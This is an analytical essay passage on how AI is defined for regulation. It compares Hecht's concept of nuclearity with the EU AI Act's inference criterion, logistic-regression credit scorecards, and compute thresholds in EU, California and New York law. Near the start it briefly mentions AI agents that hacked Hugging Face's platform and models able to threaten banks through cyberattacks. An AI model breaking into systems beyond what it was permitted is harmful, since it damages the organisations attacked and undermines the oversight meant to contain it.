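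Luccioni and LaCroix also accuse technology leaders of exaggerating what their products can do. To argue that the economic benefits are unproven, they cite, among other evidence, a study in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster but took 19 per cent longer. But the study tested tools from early 2025. By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the best models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The Hugging Face incident is also evidence against the accusation, since agents that can hack another company's platform are capable, whether or not OpenAI was negligent.

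The sceptics have a better case on open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but a "growing chasm" between these and longer, messier tasks. When the researchers had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers describe these results as initial and plan to repeat the test with better models. So any exaggeration is mostly in forecasts that AI will soon do everything, and much less in accounts of what it already does.

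Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative but reject both of the usual responses to it. One is technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and even to some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and expects technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make testing faster, whereas a determinist would ignore the trials and a defender of the status quo would accept the delay. They largely accept the claim about AI's capabilities but not the conclusion that AI will make existing institutions irrelevant.

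### Hecht's premises applied to AI

No published work appears to apply the word "nuclearity" to AI, and Hecht is not known to have commented publicly on AI. The critics above reach their conclusions without her, so applying her premises to AI is an analogy. The nearest published work is probably *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, which finds a belief in exceptionalism in debates about both nuclear weapons and military AI. It links that belief, and the idea of control, to policies that favour managing risks and limiting the spread of weapons over disarmament or preventive bans.

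Hecht starts from the fact that radiation does damage whether or not anyone measures it. Radon harmed American miners during the decades when officials refused to treat their work as nuclear. Showing that people constructed a category therefore does not show that the hazard is small. Similarly, a model that can break into a bank's computers can do so whatever regulators call it. Luccioni and LaCroix may be right that "AI" is a loose label for unlike things, but some of those things could still be very dangerous.

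The fit is worse for the risk of extinction. Radon's harm was documented before anyone argued about nuclear status, whereas the worst fears about AI concern systems that nobody has built. AI's hazard is also less fixed than uranium's. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the people who build and govern it. Uranium decays at the same rate whoever owns the mine, although a miner's dose did depend on how much his employer spent on ventilation.

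Hecht also argues that radiation alone does not make a workplace nuclear. Likewise, danger alone does not make something count as AI or as a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn observe that a country with more physics PhDs may find it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The AI label also covers things that pose little danger. Luccioni and LaCroix note that a large language model and a small, efficient statistical program can both help detect breast cancer in medical images, and people call both AI.

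Hecht also holds that it takes scientific, legal and political work to make something count as nuclear. Amodei's June proposal would require a lot of similar work for AI. Someone would have to choose the amount of computing that triggers a test, train and authorise the testers, and decide which results are unacceptable. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research by AI that could make the other risks worse. This would be a regime of perceptibility in Murphy's sense, producing good records on those four hazards and none on, say, a data centre's pollution or a chatbot that encourages delusions. Other agencies could measure those, but a similar split of responsibilities between agencies failed the American uranium miners.

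Engineering can also help draw the line between civilian and military AI. In a study covered by Hatz's review, Hickey proposes making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that inspectors could verify an agreement. The distinction would then be technopolitical, because designers would have to build it into the systems and governments would have to accept it.

The last premise is that people fight over the label because of its consequences. The Trump administration planned to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei likened this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Such a sale is easier to defend if chips count as an ordinary export than if they count as something close to weapons. Niger and France had a similar argument over the price of uranium. Chip makers gain from the sale, while an American AI company gains if its Chinese competitors can't get the chips.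 Months later, when discussing regulation of models like his own, Amodei preferred the comparison with aeroplanes. He could be consistent, because chips sold now may train the more dangerous models he expects later, but both comparisons suited his company.

Calling AI ordinary can therefore serve someone's interests as much as calling it exceptional can. Morris (2026), in *VET*, treats "AI Normalcy" as a narrative to examine alongside hype, doom and denial. A developer that wants to avoid testing before release has reason to describe its model as ordinary software. But ordinary treatment can also be strict. Luccioni and LaCroix want courts and regulators to hold AI companies to existing law on negligence, consumer protection and copyright, and a company sued under those laws might prefer to have its product treated as exceptional. An AI company could also take both positions at once, as the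 US Atomic Energy Commission did with uranium, by telling investors that its product is unprecedented and regulators that it needs no new rules.

### The missing physical marker

The analogy's main weakness is that "AI" has no physical marker like the fission and radioactivity that mark things as nuclear. South Africa's Chamber of Mines could dispute the legal status of its shafts but not the radioactivity of the rock, which anyone with an instrument could measure. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" refers to no fixed set of things, that there is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and that the things called AI may share no common nature.

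The nearest substitute is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can count it, and it depends on chips that governments can try to control. But Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model for others to copy has no exact nuclear equivalent. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

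This makes Hecht's kind of evidence harder to find for AI. She could compare American and French miners who breathed the same gas, radon, under different classifications. AI has no equivalent to hold constant, so if two governments classify two models differently, differences between the models may be the reason. It also leaves lawmakers more to decide. The IAEA had to settle at what point between ore and fuel its inspections should begin, but a legislature that wants to regulate AI must first decide which property of software to look for.

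## How legal definitions decide what counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has separate rules for large general-purpose models, but otherwise it covers software only if it meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). Six of the definition's seven elements exclude very little, so what counts as an AI system depends mostly on the remaining one, inference.

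### The EU definition, element by element

An AI system must be "machine-based". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply this term to quantum computers and even biological systems, provided they compute.

The system must also work with "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, describes this as some independence from human involvement. In the Commission's view, the requirement excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout. A program that produces its output by itself meets the requirement even if someone types in the data.

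A system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it may keep learning while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still qualify. Any system must have objectives, but these can be implicit. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A bank's program that rejects every loan applicant under eighteen meets the other requirements, since it runs on a machine, works without a person operating it, has an objective, and makes decisions that affect people. It falls outside the Act only because a person wrote the rule, so the program does not infer it. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker made the general point that conventional software can satisfy everything else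 in the definition.

Recital 12 gives inference two meanings. The first is the process of obtaining outputs, which would cover a pocket calculator. The second is the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, and it mostly determines which systems count as AI. The recital accepts machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which software reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

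Encoded expert rules are hard to distinguish from rules that people defined. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although doctors supplied their knowledge, because the software draws its own conclusions from it. It also lists search among the AI techniques, yet it excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula. IBM's Deep Blue used much the same method to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and few people called it ordinary software then. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), published on the legal blog Data Protection Report, says there is no obvious logic behind the examples.

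Practitioners also struggle with the definition. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) tested a web tool for classifying systems under the Act with 78 employees of one large company. One question in the tool was whether the software infers its responses "rather than following only fixed rules". The main difficulties included legal definitions and the Act's scope, though clear explanations and examples helped.

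### How regression moved in and out

Logistic regression is a decades-old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The method has stayed the same since 2021, but its legal status has changed repeatedly. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) recount the drafting in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had an annex of techniques that counted as AI, including machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics objected mainly that this covered a great deal of conventional software. Others worried that a fixed list would miss future techniques, or that legislators could not update it fast enough. In 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, replaced the annex with two recitals that named logistic regression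 as a machine-learning technique. The final wording dropped this example.

That wording closely follows a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's. This has made different countries' laws more alike but has also spread the same ambiguities among them.

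When the Commission consulted on how to interpret the final text, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression was AI. The Commission approved its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had granted a request to exclude systems based on logistic regression.

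In paragraph 42, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". It concedes that these models can infer, but says they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

Poretschkin and Naeven find this confusing for two reasons. First, under Recital 12, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing, so a system with that capacity should not count as basic. Second, fitting a regression is an optimisation, since it means searching for the numbers that make the formula's errors smallest, but so is training any other machine-learning model. This is unrelated to speeding up other people's optimisation methods.

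The paragraph therefore has two readings. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, take it to mean that regression is not AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues that the exemption covers only tools for improving optimisation, and that regression stays within the Act when someone uses it to make decisions about people. The second reading fits the Commission's examples better, since they include machine learning that speeds up weather simulations and none of them concerns a person's loan or job.

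The Commission also suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system is only basic data processing. The ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre" because it thinks the age of a technique should be irrelevant. The reasoning is an unusually clear example of banalization, since it treats a method as ordinary once people are used to it. If regulators applied the test consistently, neural networks would eventually count as basic data processing too.

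The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission also promises to update the guidelines.

### Scoring two loan applicants

The ambiguity matters most in lending. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. High-risk systems are generally subject to duties on risk management, data quality and documentation, and *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, adds that whoever uses such a credit system must first assess its impact on fundamental rights. But these duties apply only to AI systems, and many lenders use scorecards based on logistic regression.

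Poretschkin and Naeven, who work at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, open their paper with a sample card that covers two features:

| Monthly income | Points | Payments 30–59 days late | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 | None | 8 |
| Up to 3,000 | −4 | One | −13 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | −3 | Two or more | −29 |
| 5,000 to 7,000 | 0 | | |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 3 | | |
| 10,000 or more | 5 | | |

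An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once scores −3 − 13 = −16. Someone who earns 8,000 and has never paid late scores 3 + 8 = 11. Every 20 points double the odds that a borrower will not default on the scale the researchers use for their full scorecards. If the sample card follows the same scale, the 27-point gap makes the second applicant's odds about two and a half times as good, other things being equal.

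To make such a card, analysts first divide each feature into bands. They then give each band a number called its weight of evidence, the natural logarithm of its share of good borrowers divided by its share of defaulters. In one trial division of the researchers' data, people earning up to 2,692 a month made up 13.1 per cent of good borrowers and 17.6 per cent of defaulters, so their band got ln(13.1/17.6), or about −0.30. The regression combines these numbers in a formula:

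p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Here p is the estimated probability of the outcome, and each x is the number for one of the applicant's bands. People choose the shape of the formula in advance, and past borrowers' records determine only the weights w and the constant b. Analysts then rescale the results into points.

Whether this counts as inference depends on how much is determined by the data. Poretschkin and Naeven distinguish five levels, and the table adds how each is classified under the two readings of paragraph 42.

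| Level | What the data decide | Examples | If regression is exempt | If regression is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules, simple averages | Not AI | Not AI |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Linear and logistic regression | Not AI | AI |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Automatic selection of features | Unclear | AI |
| 3 | The structure of the model itself | Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods | AI | AI |
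| 4 | The features the model works with | Neural networks, large language models | AI | AI |

The regression is at Level 1 on this scale, but the researchers show that judging the scorecard by the regression alone can give the wrong answer. They built two full scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, and both ended in a logistic regression.

For the semi-automated card, a decision tree set the cut points between bands. At each step it made the split that best separated defaulters from the rest, within limits the researchers had set, such as a minimum band size. Another algorithm added features one at a time as long as they improved the predictions. For the manual card, the researchers studied tables of default rates, set the cut points themselves and picked the features.

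They place the manual card at Level 1 and the semi-automated one at Level 3, because the tree built part of the model from the data. The semi-automated card is AI either way, but the manual card is AI only if regression is covered.

The semi-automated and manual cards work in almost the same way. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, either card ranks the pair correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Both use the same bands for late payments. The applicant with the lower income scores −16 on both cards, while the other scores 12 on the semi-automated card and 10 on the manual one.

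Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that regulators have to examine the whole workflow. The tree is not an AI system by itself, since it only sorts incomes into bands and makes no prediction about anyone. Looking only at the final regression would miss the tree's contribution. They therefore assign a system the level of its highest-level component. They acknowledge that they introduced this rule "tacitly", and the Act does not require it.

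Human experts can also change a card's level. The card stays at Level 3 if they merge two neighbouring bands that carry the same points, because this preserves the tree's structure. But replacing the tree's cut points with their own removes the capability to infer at that stage, though automatic selection of features would still leave the card at Level 2. A lender who wanted to stay outside the Act could therefore have an analyst draw the bands by hand, with almost no effect on anyone's score.

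The classification of the manual card is questionable, however. The researchers drew its bands by looking at default rates and trying to maximise a statistical measure of predictive power, yet they treat the bands as the product of human reasoning. The data shaped both cards, and they differ in whether a person or an algorithm chose the cut points.

### Where the comparison with uranium holds

The IAEA exempted uranium from full safeguards while it was still in a mine or mill, but this did not change the uranium itself. Likewise, a scorecard can move in or out of the AI Act's scope without changing who is refused.

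Under the 2026 amendments, whether a system faces high-risk duties can depend solely on when it was introduced. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves the start of these duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If a private lender introduces a scorecard in November 2027 and a competitor introduces a similar one in January 2028, only the competitor has to comply.

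Legal status also affects what outsiders can see. The Act requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, though entries on policing and migration are not public. Peljto and colleagues relay a warning that scoring and eligibility programs with fixed rules could be missing from this database, and from any national register that copies the EU definition, even when they pose substantial risks. These gaps would resemble the miners' missing radon records, because nobody has to document a system outside the category.

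But a borrower rejected by a system outside the Act still has more protection than American uranium miners had in the 1950s, when they had no effective regulator. The amended Act leaves intact EU data-protection law, which applies whether or not a system counts as AI. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if lenders draw strongly on the score. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender has assessed them by automated processing. Discrimination law also applies to lenders, whatever method they use.

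The two exclusions also follow different principles. The IAEA drew its line roughly according to how far uranium was from being usable in a bomb. Whether a program has the capability to infer depends on how developers made it, which is a much less direct guide to whom it might harm.

### Should the law define AI at all?

Supporters of a narrow definition want certainty. Sun and colleagues argue that clear terms make enforcement more consistent and help developers understand their responsibilities. A narrow definition also addresses the main complaint about the 2021 draft, which was that it wrote rules for all software. Few people would want a payroll program to need the same paperwork as a system that screens job applicants.

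That complaint is weaker against the Act as a whole, because meeting the definition rarely leads to duties. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, since the duties apply mainly to listed uses. The Act also includes a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments softened. A broader definition would add few serious burdens for payroll software. It would mostly bring in programs that already do sensitive work, such as the manual scorecard.

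A better defence is that the Act addresses problems peculiar to AI. The European Union lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency among these problems. A scorecard is predictable and anyone can read it, so a lender has good reason to object to rules designed for opaque systems. The defence is weaker on bias, because a regression is fitted to data on past borrowers and can repeat any unfairness in their records.

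Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI regulation, argued in 2023 that the law should not rely on a definition of AI, because most existing definitions do not meet the requirements for a legal one. Schuett proposed that legislators start from the risks they want to reduce and name the designs, uses or capabilities that cause them. A rule on credit decisions would then cover both scorecards, regardless of who drew the income bands.

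This would solve the problem of regression, but people would then argue over other terms, as the 2026 amendments show. Legislators left Article 3(1) alone but rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk, because they feared that the old wording caught more systems than the risks justified. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into its own sector's law, which must provide equivalent protection by August 2028. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has meanwhile drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

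A new annex again lists technologies, with codes for expert systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and "Agentic AI". The list describes what each assessment body is competent to check and does not affect what counts as AI, so a gap in it would matter less than a gap in the 2021 annex.

### Counting computation instead

The AI Act uses a computing threshold to single out the largest models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The 2026 amendments did not change this threshold.

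American states have set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10²⁶, but required the computing to cost more than $100 million as well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

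Developers can estimate whether a model will cross the EU's compute threshold before they train it, without having to decide whether it infers. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and by the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training on 15 trillion tokens gives 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, while 20 trillion tokens gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above it.

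The different thresholds also make it possible to compare how the same AI model is treated under two legal statuses, which is otherwise hard to do. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model in California, just as uranium mining had different legal statuses in France and the United States. The comparison may still show little about whether the status protects anyone, because a company that sells one model worldwide may take the same precautions everywhere.

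A numerical threshold is easy to apply but also easy to change. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold as technology develops. If it raised the figure tenfold, some models would no longer be classed as posing systemic risk, even though the models themselves had not changed, just as over-exposed miners in Gabon were no longer counted as over-exposed when their employer adopted a looser limit. Raising the threshold could be justified, because an amount of computing that only a few companies can afford today may become common.

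Because computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, legislators have added other tests. The New York bill of June 2025 covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's outputs. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its performance in tests or its number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. In either case, officials have to judge what the model can do.
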